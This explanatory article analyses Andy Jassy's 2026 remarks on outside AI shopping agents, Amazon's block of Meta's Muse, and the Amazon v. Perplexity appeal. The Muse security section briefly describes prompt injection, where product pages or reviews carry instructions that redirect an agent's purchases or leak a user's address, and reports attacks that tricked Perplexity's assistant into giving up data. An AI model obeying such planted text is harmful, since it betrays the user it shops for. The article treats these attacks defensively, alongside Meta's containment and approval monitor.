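# Amazon CEO Andy Jassy's dismissal of outside AI shopping agents such as Meta's Muse (October 2026)

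## AI shopping agents, Meta's Muse and Amazon's store

An AI shopping agent is software that searches for, compares and buys goods on a person's instruction, within limits they set, such as a price, a brand or a delivery date. Online retailers disagree about whether to let such software into their stores. In September 2026 Meta released Muse, a personal AI agent, and Amazon blocked it from its store the same month. On 29 October Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that few customers buy through other companies' agents because the experience is "still not great", according to *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* (Herrera, 2026).

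Much of the dispute is about who runs the agent. An outside agent, or third-party agent, is a shopping agent run by a company other than the store it buys from. Muse is an outside agent wherever it shops, because Meta runs it and is not the retailer. Jassy's term is "horizontal agent", meaning a general assistant that works across many stores. A store's own agent, such as Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, belongs to the retailer.

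### Three ways AI can lead to a sale

The phrase "AI shopping" covers at least three arrangements, and they differ in who looks at the store's pages.

In an AI referral, an AI tool sends a person to a store. For example, someone asks ChatGPT or Gemini for a highly rated espresso machine under $500 (an example from PayPal's guide for shoppers, *What is agentic commerce?*), gets some options with a link, and clicks. Little changes for the retailer, since a person still visits, looks around and may buy. Retailers judge this traffic by its conversion rate, the share of visits that end in a purchase.

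A checkout inside a chatbot lets a shopper choose a product and pay without leaving the conversation. The chatbot's software sends the order to the retailer through an API, a channel for exchanging data between programs. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe announced a checkout of this kind for ChatGPT, called Instant Checkout, on 29 September 2025, according to the trade publication PPC Land's article *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp US only*. Consumer Reports' *Enhancing Trust in Agentic Commerce* describes a prototype in which a shopper asks an AI adviser for a stainless steel pan, taps "Buy It For Me" and enrols a credit card, without visiting the retailer's site. Retailers normally have to agree before an agent can send them orders by API. On Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, an agent using one such channel needs approval from Shopify and then from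 each merchant, according to a developer cited by PPC Land.

An agent that operates a store's website uses the pages that the retailer designed for people. It opens them in a browser, types into the search box, puts an item in the basket and fills in the checkout form. Because it needs no special channel, it can visit stores that never agreed to its use.

Muse appears able to do all three. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected the app's code within hours of its release, found three checkout modes, PPC Land reports. One drives a browser and types card details into the merchant's form, another places orders with Shopify merchants through APIs, and the third covers sites that use Stripe. A user who declines all of these modes can finish the purchase on the merchant's own website, which amounts to a referral. This is one outsider's reading of the code, not Meta's documentation, but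 it explains why people discussing what Muse does to a store may have different things in mind.

A retailer that reports a surge in AI referrals is counting people who came and shopped for themselves. The surge is weak evidence either way about whether they would let software do the buying.

### How Muse makes a purchase

PYMNTS, a news outlet that covers payments, asked Muse to reorder six rolls of toilet paper on Amazon, one of three tests in its article *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help*. Users text such instructions to Muse in its app or in WhatsApp. In its launch announcement, Meta (2026) describes an agent that keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back when something changes or when it needs approval.

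To reorder an item, Muse has to read the user's order history, which requires a login. In the test, the user first had to share Amazon credentials through a secure link. Meta says that passwords, including those users type into the browser, go into secure storage, and that Muse can use them without having access to the passwords themselves.

Muse browses on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud rather than on the user's phone. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others but has its own operating system and files. Each user gets one. Tarek Sheasha, a software engineer and vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described the design on launch day in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026). Sheasha writes that the machine runs Linux and has its own browser, with enough storage, memory and processing power to run several jobs at once. The user can watch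 the browser at work, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

Meta has added a second boundary inside that machine by keeping Muse, its working files and its tools in a container, an isolated environment with its own file system and limited powers over the operating system. Full administrator rights inside the container do not extend outside it. The services that matter most for security, including the ones that handle credentials, run outside the container.

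This wall exists because a shopping agent reads text written by strangers. A product page or customer review could contain instructions telling the agent to buy a different item or send the user's address somewhere. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Meta trained its model to guard against it, and separate models and classifiers inspect the main model's inputs and outputs. But Sheasha does not rely on the model catching every attack. The design assumes that the agent may already be under attack and tries to limit what a hijacked agent could do, which is a more credible basis for security than a promise that nobody will ever fool the model.

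Sentinel, a second agent that runs on the same machine but outside Muse's compartment, does much of that limiting. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel lets it through, and Muse cannot override it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), Sentinel compares each outgoing action with the permissions already in force. If none of them covers the action, Sentinel notifies the user and asks for approval. It can also block an action outright. Axios reports that a user can limit a permission to a single task, service or transaction, or to a period of time.

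For the toilet paper, Muse would normally open Amazon's pages and read product descriptions without interruption, but it would need the user's approval to place the order. It stops before actions that are hard to undo and shows the user a card with explicit accept and reject options. Meta chose not to require approval at every step. Its executives told Axios that people who face constant requests start approving them by reflex, which defeats the purpose.

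Muse pays through Link, Stripe's digital wallet, after the user approves the transaction total in the chat. Stripe says that at the more than one million businesses that accept Link, Muse can check out with the payment method the user has saved there. For other businesses, Link issues a single-use virtual card, valid only for the approved purchase. Muse never receives the underlying card details in either case. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* adds that Link can restrict such a credential by amount, currency and merchant, so a number issued for a $12 order at one shop should be of little use to anyone who steals it. For now a person must review every request, but Stripe plans to let users set spending limits and decide when an agent may pay without asking.

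Users can later check a full log of what Muse has done. Link's purchase protections include cover for damaged or lost items and free returns on eligible purchases. It is less clear how much American buyers can claim, because PPC Land found that Link's help page gave its limits in pounds sterling, although Muse had launched only in the United States.

This account of how the system should work comes from the companies that built it, and Meta concedes some limits. Sheasha writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", and Meta offers outside researchers up to $300,000 for reporting security flaws, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. The system is weaker at keeping users' data private from Meta itself. Company policy forbids staff to look inside a user's machine, but SiliconANGLE reports that a Meta engineering executive acknowledged to Wired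 that the company technically could. Meta has promised to release Muse Confidential VM, a version encrypted with a key that only the user holds, later in 2026. Meta may also use the queries that users send to its models unless they opt out, but it says it keeps conversations away from its advertising systems.

These protections do much more for the user than for the store, which receives a browser session in which a program is using a customer's account.

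### Release and downloads

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 for iPhones, Android phones and the web. It has a free version and two paid ones, at $20 and $100 a month. The free version includes up to 100 million tokens a week (a token is a fragment of text, roughly four characters). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that this should be enough for the vast majority of users.

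Meta gives away a lot of computing through Muse, which carries no advertising. *Muse’s mission* (Reece, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying at Meta Connect, the company's annual event, that Meta expected to profit over time by "taking a small fee from transactions". If that is still the plan, Muse's income depends largely on purchases, so a large store that shuts it out reduces Meta's income and makes Muse less convenient for its users.

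Muse passed 730,000 downloads within five days, which put it ahead of ChatGPT and Claude, according to CNBC figures cited by Deutscher (2026) in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*. By 18 September it had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's chart of free iPhone apps in the United States, Hall (2026) reported in *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app*. The research firm Sensor Tower later estimated that Muse had 10.2 million US downloads within 40 days of launch, and only 11 other apps had reached 10 million that quickly, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). In the second half of October, Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the assistant. Manga (2026) reported in November, in *Could Meta Muse change How You Use AI?*, that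 Muse had since reached Britain.

Some of this growth came from heavy promotion. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse accounted for 39% of Meta's advertising spending in the first weeks of October, up from 23% in September. It also estimated that 30% of new users came back a week later. The download figures show that a great many Americans were curious enough to try a personal agent, but they are a poor guide to how many kept using it and a poorer one to how many bought anything with it.

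### How Amazon's store earns money

Amazon's store has four main sources of income. Amazon buys goods and resells them at a margin. It also lets independent sellers list their products beside its own, and charges them a commission on each sale and further fees if they want Amazon to store and deliver the goods. It sells advertising, much of it sponsored listings, which sellers pay to have placed in the store's search results. And it charges for Prime, a membership whose fast delivery gives people a reason to start their shopping at Amazon.

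If an outside agent placed the order, Amazon would still earn its margin or commission and ship the parcel, and Prime members would still pay for Prime. Its advertising revenue would be at risk. Sellers pay Amazon for sponsored listings so that a person searching for toilet paper, for example, will notice their products while scrolling. When Muse runs the search, the listings may still be on the page, but no shopper is looking at them. Herrera calls these advertisements a key profit driver for Amazon and identifies the loss of human visitors as the threat from Muse.

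Prime and the habit of starting at Amazon could also lose some of their value, though more slowly. Most people do not check three shops before buying toilet paper, because the saving is not worth the effort. An agent that works across many stores can compare them with almost no effort, and Walmart and Best Buy are among the retailers that have agreed to welcome Muse.

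## What Jassy said on 29 October 2026 and how his argument runs

Jassy made his remarks on Amazon's third-quarter earnings call, where executives present results and take analysts' questions. Shopping agents were a small part of the call. Amazon (2026) had just reported that net sales rose 12% to $201.9 billion, and that sales at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing business, rose 39.3%, their fastest growth in nearly five years. Jassy spoke at length about AWS and Amazon's spending on AI. The store grew more slowly, with online sales up only 2%, according to *Amazon CEO says retail business is being slept on* (James, 2026). Jassy thought that "some folks are sleeping a bit" on how far the store had come.

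### His words and the reporters' words

*Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web, quotes Jassy most fully. "Few customers are doing much shopping this way yet," he said, because "the experience is still not great, nor more convenient" than going "to a retailer directly to research or one-click order there". A one-click order uses the address and card the store has on file.

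Herrera, who covered the call for Fortune, ends the quotation at "directly", which leaves out Jassy's standard of comparison. He was comparing outside agents with about the easiest purchase there is, a single tap by an existing customer. An agent has little room to improve on that, but far more when someone is comparing five shops or buying from one for the first time.

Jassy also said that Amazon expects to work with "horizontal agents" but believes its own assistant "is going to be the primary shopping agent customers use to shop Amazon".

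Jassy did not name Muse. It was the obvious example so soon after the block, but his remarks apply equally to any other horizontal agent.

Two further points appear in the coverage only as paraphrase. Constantin reports that Jassy argued Alexa for Shopping already has a customer's purchase history, shipping address and payment details. Both reporters write that he denied outside agents had caused the quarter's disappointing advertising results. Herrera's opening sentence, in which Jassy tells investors "not to worry about bots invading its online store and rendering it useless", is a looser summary. Neither reporter quotes him as speaking of bots, invasions or a useless store.

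Herrera does not say whether Jassy was reading prepared remarks or answering an analyst. The phrasing suggests he was reading. People seldom say "nor more convenient than" when speaking unprepared, and Jassy spoke much more loosely when he answered a question on the same subject a year earlier: "Right now, I would say the customer experience is not," as Customer Experience Dive (2025) printed it. If he was reading, Amazon chose to raise the matter itself, presumably because it expected investors to be worried. This is a guess based on style, though, and whether his argument is sound does not depend on it.

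### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the remarks make an argument with four premises:

1. Few customers do much shopping through outside agents yet.
2. The reason is that the experience is not great, and is no more convenient than going to the retailer directly.
3. Alexa for Shopping already knows a customer's orders, address and payment details, so it will be the main agent people use to shop at Amazon.
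4. Outside agents did not cause the weak growth in Amazon's advertising revenue in the third quarter.

The conclusion of Jassy's argument is that outside agents will not make Amazon's store irrelevant. Jassy did not number his points, and the conclusion relies on Herrera's paraphrase. It is still a fair reading, because it is hard to see why else a chief executive would tell investors these four things.

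Premises 1 and 2 are about the present, and Jassy's use of "yet" and "still" leaves open that things may change. Premise 4 is about a quarter that had already ended. Premise 3 combines a claim about what the assistant knows now with a forecast that it will be the main agent. The conclusion is also a forecast, so Jassy needs a reason to think that whatever holds outside agents back will continue to do so. The only reason he gives is the customer information in premise 3, so his argument depends mainly on that.

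Other shopping agents could also get that information. A shopper only has to give an app an address and card number once, and Muse users already pay through Stripe's wallet. The order history is a real advantage, because Amazon holds it and it may go back many years, but an agent could read that too if the customer let it log in. Muse can't read it because Amazon refuses to let Muse in. If Amazon keeps refusing, Alexa for Shopping will be the main agent at Amazon regardless of its quality, because its rivals will be shut out.

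The forecast in premise 3 is also narrower than the conclusion, so it could be true even if the conclusion is false. Jassy predicted which agent people will use "to shop Amazon". If someone asks Muse for toilet paper and Muse buys it from Walmart, Amazon loses the sale, but the purchase doesn't count against the forecast because that person didn't shop at Amazon. Alexa for Shopping could be the leading agent on Amazon while fewer and fewer people shop there.

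Premise 2 blames low use on poor quality, when several causes are possible. When Jassy spoke, Muse had been available for about seven weeks, and Amazon had been blocking it for much of that time. Few people would have done much shopping through it even if the experience had been excellent. The forecast depends on which cause is right. If it is poor quality, outside agents have to improve before they can threaten anyone. If it is newness, use will grow with time. If it is the block, Amazon is citing a result of its own policy as evidence that customers aren't interested.

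In premise 4, Jassy answers investors' question about one set of results. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%*, links the slowdown to Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale, which moved to June and so fell outside the quarter. Jassy's denial is easy to believe because Muse had been out for only about three weeks when the quarter ended, too short a time for any agent to do much damage to a business that size. For the same reason, the denial is almost no evidence of what agents might do over three years.

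Amazon has a lot at stake because outside agents would put its advertising income at risk, and Jassy included that income in his case for the store. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a report on the call for a Chinese financial news site, writes that Jassy knew of no other retailer near Amazon's size that was growing as fast with a double-digit operating margin, counting advertising.

### What he said on earlier calls

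The "still" in "still not great" refers to a judgement Jassy gave a year earlier. On the October 2025 call, John Blackledge, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, asked how Amazon would serve customers who buy through autonomous agents. According to Modern Retail's *Amazon CEO expects to ‘find ways’ to partner* (2025), Jassy replied that agents that buy for people could transform online shopping. He said Amazon was already in conversations about outside agents and expected to partner with some eventually.

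But Jassy said the experience had to become good first. "There's no personalization, there's no shopping history," he said, adding that delivery estimates were "frequently wrong" and prices "often wrong". Digital Commerce 360 (2025) describes his plan as a dual path, with Amazon building its own agents and also partnering with other companies' agents.

These complaints were specific and checkable, and Amazon could fix all of them. It knows the price of each item in its store, when a parcel is likely to arrive and what the customer bought last year. An agent that received this information from Amazon under an agreement would not have to scrape it from web pages and get it wrong. Whether or not Jassy intended this, the complaints also worked as a negotiating position, since they described problems that only Amazon's cooperation could fix.

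Modern Retail points out that Amazon was already blocking outside agents then, so its combination of blocking agents and talking about partnership is at least a year old. Amazon was also running an outside agent of its own. Customer Experience Dive mentions Buy for Me, a tool that lets Amazon make purchases on other companies' sites.

In the first half of 2026, Jassy emphasized Amazon's own products. On the first-quarter call, he described agentic AI (AI that carries out tasks rather than only answering questions) as a work in progress, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Puts AI Agents to Work as Sales Top $200 Billion* (2026). The remark is weak evidence of his view of outside shopping agents, because the term also covers office software. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) lists Rufus, the assistant that later became part of Alexa for Shopping, among the positive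 highlights.

By the July call, Amazon had merged Rufus with Alexa+, the newer version of its voice assistant. Jassy reported that active users of the combined assistant had nearly doubled during the second quarter and that interactions were up fivefold from a year earlier, according to *Amazon customers are embracing Alexa for Shopping* (Wassel, 2026). He also told analysts that the assistant's American users spent over 40% more per order than other customers, a figure that was 50% in October.

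Between October 2025 and October 2026, Jassy's complaint about outside agents changed more than the stated policy did. In 2025 he named particular errors, but in the 2026 remarks that Herrera and Constantin quote, he gave a general verdict and added a test of convenience. That test is harder to pass, because an agent could show the right price and delivery date, remember every past order, and still be no more convenient than one click. Jassy may have left out the earlier complaints because agents had improved, or he may only have been brief. The few quoted sentences are not enough to tell. A company hoping to meet Amazon's conditions would have found the 2025 version more useful, because in it Jassy named what needed fixing.

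Jassy still expected Amazon to work with outside agents, but he gave the idea less prominence. In 2025 he had presented partnership as one of two paths. A year later he mentioned it only in a clause beginning with "though", and his main statement was that Amazon's own assistant would come first. The simplest explanation is that Amazon had more of its own to promote by then and less need of outside agents, since Rufus had grown to several hundred million users.

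### How the press told it

Most of the news coverage linked Jassy's remarks to Muse, although he had not mentioned it. In Herrera's headline, Jassy calls "shopping agents like Meta's Muse" not great, but the article explains that he did not name the product. The headline makes his judgement of a whole category read almost like a review of one app, though it is defensible because Muse is the kind of agent he was describing.

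The line about uselessness then spread to TechRadar, where Moore (2026), in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy says he isn't worried*, combined the paraphrase and the quotation in a single headline. It says Jassy "isn't worried" about agents that are "still not great" or about bots "rendering the site useless". The headline puts only "still not great" in quotation marks, but a reader could easily take the rest as his words too. It also says that Jassy himself isn't worried, whereas Herrera wrote that he told investors not to worry, as chief executives generally do.

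The remarks changed further in translation. 环球网's *亚马逊CEO评价第三方AI购物助手* (2026), a Chinese report based on Fortune's, attributes to Jassy himself the view that such agents pose no great threat to Amazon. In Argentina, the headline of iProUP's *CEO de Amazon desestima los agentes de compras con IA* (2026) has him explaining why the agents "aún no sirven" (roughly "are no use yet"). The quotation marks are in the headline, and the phrase is much harsher than "still not great". The summary below it adds that the experience is inferior to buying from a retailer. Jassy had said only that it was no more convenient, so it could still be just as convenient.

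Constantin's account is the most useful of these for following Jassy's reasoning. Her headline presents a contest over which assistant people will use in Amazon's store, which is close to what Jassy was talking about. She also quotes in full his sentence about working with horizontal agents. Herrera's article leaves that sentence out, so someone who read only that article would not know that Jassy expected to work with outside agents.

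The exchange with Meta was more newsworthy than its share of the call would suggest, but reporters who covered the whole call gave it less room. James led with the remark about people sleeping on the store's progress. 鲍's own summary, which precedes a translation of the call, covers the cloud business, data centre spending, groceries and warehouse robots, and does not mention shopping agents.

### Whether "dismisses" is the right word

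In October 2026, Jassy told investors that hardly anyone was doing much shopping through outside agents and that the agents themselves were to blame. This part of what he said came close to dismissing the agents as they stood then.

Jassy objected to agents that stand between Amazon and its shoppers, not to agents in general. On the same call, according to the translation that 鲍 published, he reported that tens of thousands of customers were using AWS's service for building and running agents, and that they had deployed twice as many agents in the third quarter as in the previous three quarters combined. Amazon makes money when other companies build agents on its cloud, and Jassy was plainly pleased about it.

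"Plays down" would be more accurate than "dismisses", which suggests that Jassy thinks outside shopping agents are worthless. He said he did "anticipate working with" them, and a year earlier he had said that agents could transform the way people shop.

The case for the stronger word rests on what Amazon has done. When Jassy spoke about horizontal agents, he named no partner, date or terms. He had voiced much the same expectation in October 2025, and the most prominent event of the following year was Amazon's decision to block the most popular new agent on the market. The block is better evidence of Amazon's intent than the expectation, which is weak evidence because Jassy can repeat it without committing the company to anything.

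## Why Amazon blocked Muse, and whether a store may refuse a customer's agent

Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday 20 September 2026, twelve days after Meta released the agent. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a popup that began "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" and reminded them that they had agreed to those conditions. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported the block that night, and *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) gave a fuller account the next day.

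Lara Hendrickson, an Amazon spokeswoman, told Bloomberg that apps that buy from other businesses on customers' behalf should "operate openly" and accept a business's decision not to take part. She compared Muse to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants, and online travel agencies, which sell seats for airlines.

The comparison with delivery apps only partly fits. A delivery app lists a restaurant's dishes under its own brand, and customers may blame the restaurant if the food arrives cold, so the restaurant has good reason to want a say in whether it is listed. Muse opens Amazon's own pages in the customer's own account, which is closer to sending a friend to the store. But Zuckerberg has said that Meta expects to earn a fee on transactions, which a friend usually wouldn't.

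Meta did not comment when Bloomberg, Business Insider and GeekWire asked. Its reply to Amazon is therefore limited to its refusal to remove the store and what it had already published about Muse's security. Most of the other answers to Amazon's reasons come from Perplexity, an AI start-up that Amazon sued over a similar agent in 2025, and lawyers who have written about that case.

### What a request tells a website

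A browser opens a page by sending the website a request. The request includes the address of the page and usually some cookies, short pieces of text that the site stored in the browser earlier and that let a store recognize a logged-in customer. It also includes the network address to which the site should send its answer, and a line called the user agent string, in which the software gives its own name and version.

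When an agent shops in a customer's account, its requests carry that customer's cookies. The store can't easily tell whether the customer or a program is clicking unless the software gives its name in the user agent string, a practice called agent identification. The store can't verify the name from the string alone, because any software can put any text there.

Amazon runs software of this kind too. Its developer pages describe Amzn-User, a program that fetches live information from other companies' websites when a customer asks a question. The program's user agent string resembles an ordinary browser's but includes "Amzn-User/0.1", so sites can identify it. Amazon warns that because a user may have started the visit, the program may not obey every instruction in robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Makers of outside agents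 use a similar argument against Amazon. The cases differ, though, because Amzn-User identifies itself, and looking up facts on a web page is a smaller step than logging in to someone's account.

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) include "Agent Terms" for any software or service that acts "autonomous[ly] or semi-autonomous[ly]" for a person or company. An agent must put the word "Agent" and its name in the user agent string of every request. It must not pass itself off as human, must answer truthfully if Amazon asks whether it is a computer, and must not evade Amazon's measures to limit agents. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, recorded the same wording on 11 August 2026 in *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, so the rules were in place before Muse came out.

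Amazon can refuse an agent even if it identifies itself. Under the same terms, an agent must stay away if Amazon asks it to, and Amazon may limit any agent "at our sole discretion". Once Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store, Muse would have been in breach even if it had always identified itself.

Amazon has not published how it recognizes Muse. If software identifies itself, a store can generally block it by name. Otherwise, the store has to judge from other signs and risks blocking real customers by mistake. Stores therefore have good reason to want agents to identify themselves, but an agent's maker has little reason to provide that identification if the only result will be a block.

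### Amazon's reasons and the answers to them

Amazon told GeekWire that Meta never said Muse would visit the store, and that the agent does not identify itself while browsing. Meta did not respond publicly. This is the hardest of the complaints to answer, because the rule was public and adding a name to the user agent string is trivial. The best defence is that identifying the agent under Amazon's terms lets Amazon block it, for commercial reasons as easily as for security. But that is an objection to how Amazon might use the information, and it is still reasonable for a store to want to know who is visiting.

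Amazon's second complaint is about Muse's access to customer accounts. Deutscher reports that Muse can open a customer's account pages and purchase history if the customer prompts it to. According to GeekWire, Amazon believes this "amounts to an undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts". Business Insider reported that Amazon also accuses Muse of scraping account data (copying it from the pages).

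Customers can reply that the purchase history is theirs and that they asked Muse to look at it. That is a good reason to let Muse check which toilet paper they bought last time so it can reorder it. It is a weaker reason to let Muse read the rest of the account, which may include the addresses of relatives who received gifts, or purchases by other members of the household, who never agreed to this. How much of this Muse reads, and how long Meta keeps it, matters more than whether Muse looks at the history at all.

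On security, Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had written in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Both statements can be true, because Amazon is referring to what Meta stores and Meta to what the agent can see. Even if the agent can't see a customer's Amazon password, another company now holds a working copy of it.

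Amazon had better evidence for its security complaint against Perplexity than it has offered against Muse. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, cited published reports of attacks in which outsiders tricked the assistant in Perplexity's browser into giving up data. Amazon points to no comparable incident in the coverage of the Muse block, so its worry about Muse is a sensible precaution with little evidence behind it so far.

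Amazon also told Business Insider that agents skip the personalized parts of its pages, so customers get products that don't reflect their history. Kaba had made this point about Perplexity in more detail, writing that its agent might miss the best price or delivery method and did not offer to add an item to an existing delivery.

These are real losses, but they fall on the customer, who can stop using the agent if she minds. Perplexity gave a less charitable explanation in its appeal, arguing that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon did not include advertising among its reasons for blocking Muse. But its recommendations and sponsored listings appear on the same pages, so an agent that skips the recommendations also skips the ads, and Amazon would have a motive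 to object even if every customer were happy with the agent.

The remaining reason, given in the popup, is Amazon's conditions of use. This reason would be enough without the others. Even if Meta added the name to its requests, deleted every password and limited what Muse reads, Amazon could still refuse Muse under its terms. The complaints about conduct explain why Amazon might want to keep Muse out, but its claim to be entitled to do so rests on the idea that a store may choose which agents it serves.

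### Whose permission counts

When Muse shops through someone's Amazon account, the account and the money belong to the customer, but Amazon's computers handle the requests. Nobody disputes that Muse needs the customer's consent, but there is disagreement over whether it also needs Amazon's.

Suppose a lawyer gives her assistant her Amazon password and asks him to reorder printer paper. Few people would think he has to contact Amazon first. Amazon's terms say she should keep her password confidential, but they also make her responsible for everything that happens under her account, so Amazon knows whom to pursue if something goes wrong. Her consent seems to be enough. But suppose Amazon then writes to the assistant and tells him to stay out. Shops can bar particular people, and he couldn't insist on coming in just because he was shopping for the lawyer.

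A browser that fills in forms is a different case. Apple's Safari will enter a saved address and card number at checkout, and Apple does not ask Amazon's permission for this. If Amazon objected, most customers would think it was none of Amazon's business what software they use on their own computers to fill in a box. Here the customer's consent seems to be enough even after the store says no. (Read literally, Amazon's definition of an agent might cover this feature too, since it acts semi-autonomously at a person's instruction.)

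An agent that doesn't identify itself still has the customer's consent, as a browser or a lawyer's assistant does, and nobody calls the assistant a fraud for not announcing himself. But Amazon has published a rule that agents must identify themselves. An agent that stays silent prevents Amazon from deciding whether to refuse it, as Amazon could refuse the assistant. Its silence is therefore harder to defend than it would be at a store that hasn't asked, where it would do no harm.

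So a store's say over Muse depends a good deal on whether Muse is more like the assistant or the browser. If it is a helper who goes to the store in the customer's place, the customer's consent is enough only until the store objects, but the store has much less say if Muse is a tool the customer uses to do her own shopping. Muse has features of both. It follows instructions and stops for approval before it buys, but it also searches, compares and chooses while its user is doing something else.

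In his comments on *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, sees drawbacks to both enforcing websites' restrictions and ignoring them. If courts enforce every restriction in a website's terms, ordinary people could get into legal trouble for visiting sites without checking the rules first. But Amazon had made its wishes perfectly clear, and he asks why the law shouldn't back them up. Websites need some power to keep out hostile visitors, but he expects them to claim more than they need.

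### Amazon v. Perplexity

A federal appeals court took up a version of this question in August 2026, in Amazon's case against Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant that can shop.

By Amazon's account, the dispute began in November 2024. A Perplexity feature called Buy with Pro was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, and Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon noticed that Comet's assistant was working inside customers' own accounts while Comet presented itself as Google's Chrome browser. Kaba writes that Perplexity refused to identify the assistant, that Amazon then put up a technical barrier, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. His letter gave Perplexity until 3 November to comply.

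Amazon sued the next day in the federal court for the Northern District of California. It was Amazon's first lawsuit against an AI company over shopping agents, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and on California's equivalent. Both prohibit accessing computers without authorization, and the CFAA also carries criminal penalties.

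On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that restrains one side until the court has decided the case. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized the access, and that customers' permission made no difference. The order barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

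The order had no practical effect. Chesney suspended it for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, then suspended the order until the court had heard the appeal. *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (Riley, 2026) reports that at the hearing on 11 June one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the ban under a law that Congress passed decades before AI agents existed.

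On 4 August the three judges unanimously set the injunction aside. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that their reasoning depended on the word "access". To win a civil claim under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon had shown the loss, but the judges did not think it was likely to show that Perplexity had accessed anything.

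The judges started from the Supreme Court's view in *Van Buren* that to access a computer is to enter it. They concluded that when someone shops with Comet, the user is the one who enters Amazon's computers, since the user is at the keyboard and has an account. They ruled out the assistant because the law applies to people and companies, and the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity is a company, so the law could in principle apply to it. But Comet runs on the user's own computer, which requests each page from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The judges held that receiving pictures of a page and returning instructions is not the same as entering the server that the page came from.

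The claim under Californian law failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly. The judges also warned that if, as Amazon argued, using an agent without its permission counted as unauthorized access, ordinary shoppers might be committing a crime, and courts are supposed to resolve doubts about criminal statutes in favour of the accused. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the judges as adding that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

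Perplexity had compared its assistant to Safari filling in an address. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The judges declined to choose between the two comparisons and decided the case on narrower grounds, so their ruling is less useful than it could have been for deciding whether an agent is more like a helper or a piece of equipment.

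The appeals court only removed the temporary ban and sent the case back to Chesney's court, though Deutscher writes that it dismissed the case. The judges limited their decision to the meaning of "access" on the facts before them, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. In a footnote, which McCarthy's post reproduces, they said that the outcome "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" through its terms of service for users.

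Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon blocked Muse ten days later.

On Monday 21 September, the day after the block began, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. This is probably the claim that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, since much of the ruling depends on it, though this is an inference. If Amazon proves that claim false, Perplexity will lose the fact that helped it most. Constantin adds that Amazon now relies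 on contract law rather than hacking law, an approach the judges had pointed out in their footnote.

### What the ruling leaves open for Muse

Comet and Muse differ on the point that decided the appeal. Comet runs on the shopper's computer, but Muse's browser runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computer requests and receives each product page that Muse opens. A court could follow the August ruling and still find that Meta, unlike Perplexity, accesses Amazon's servers.

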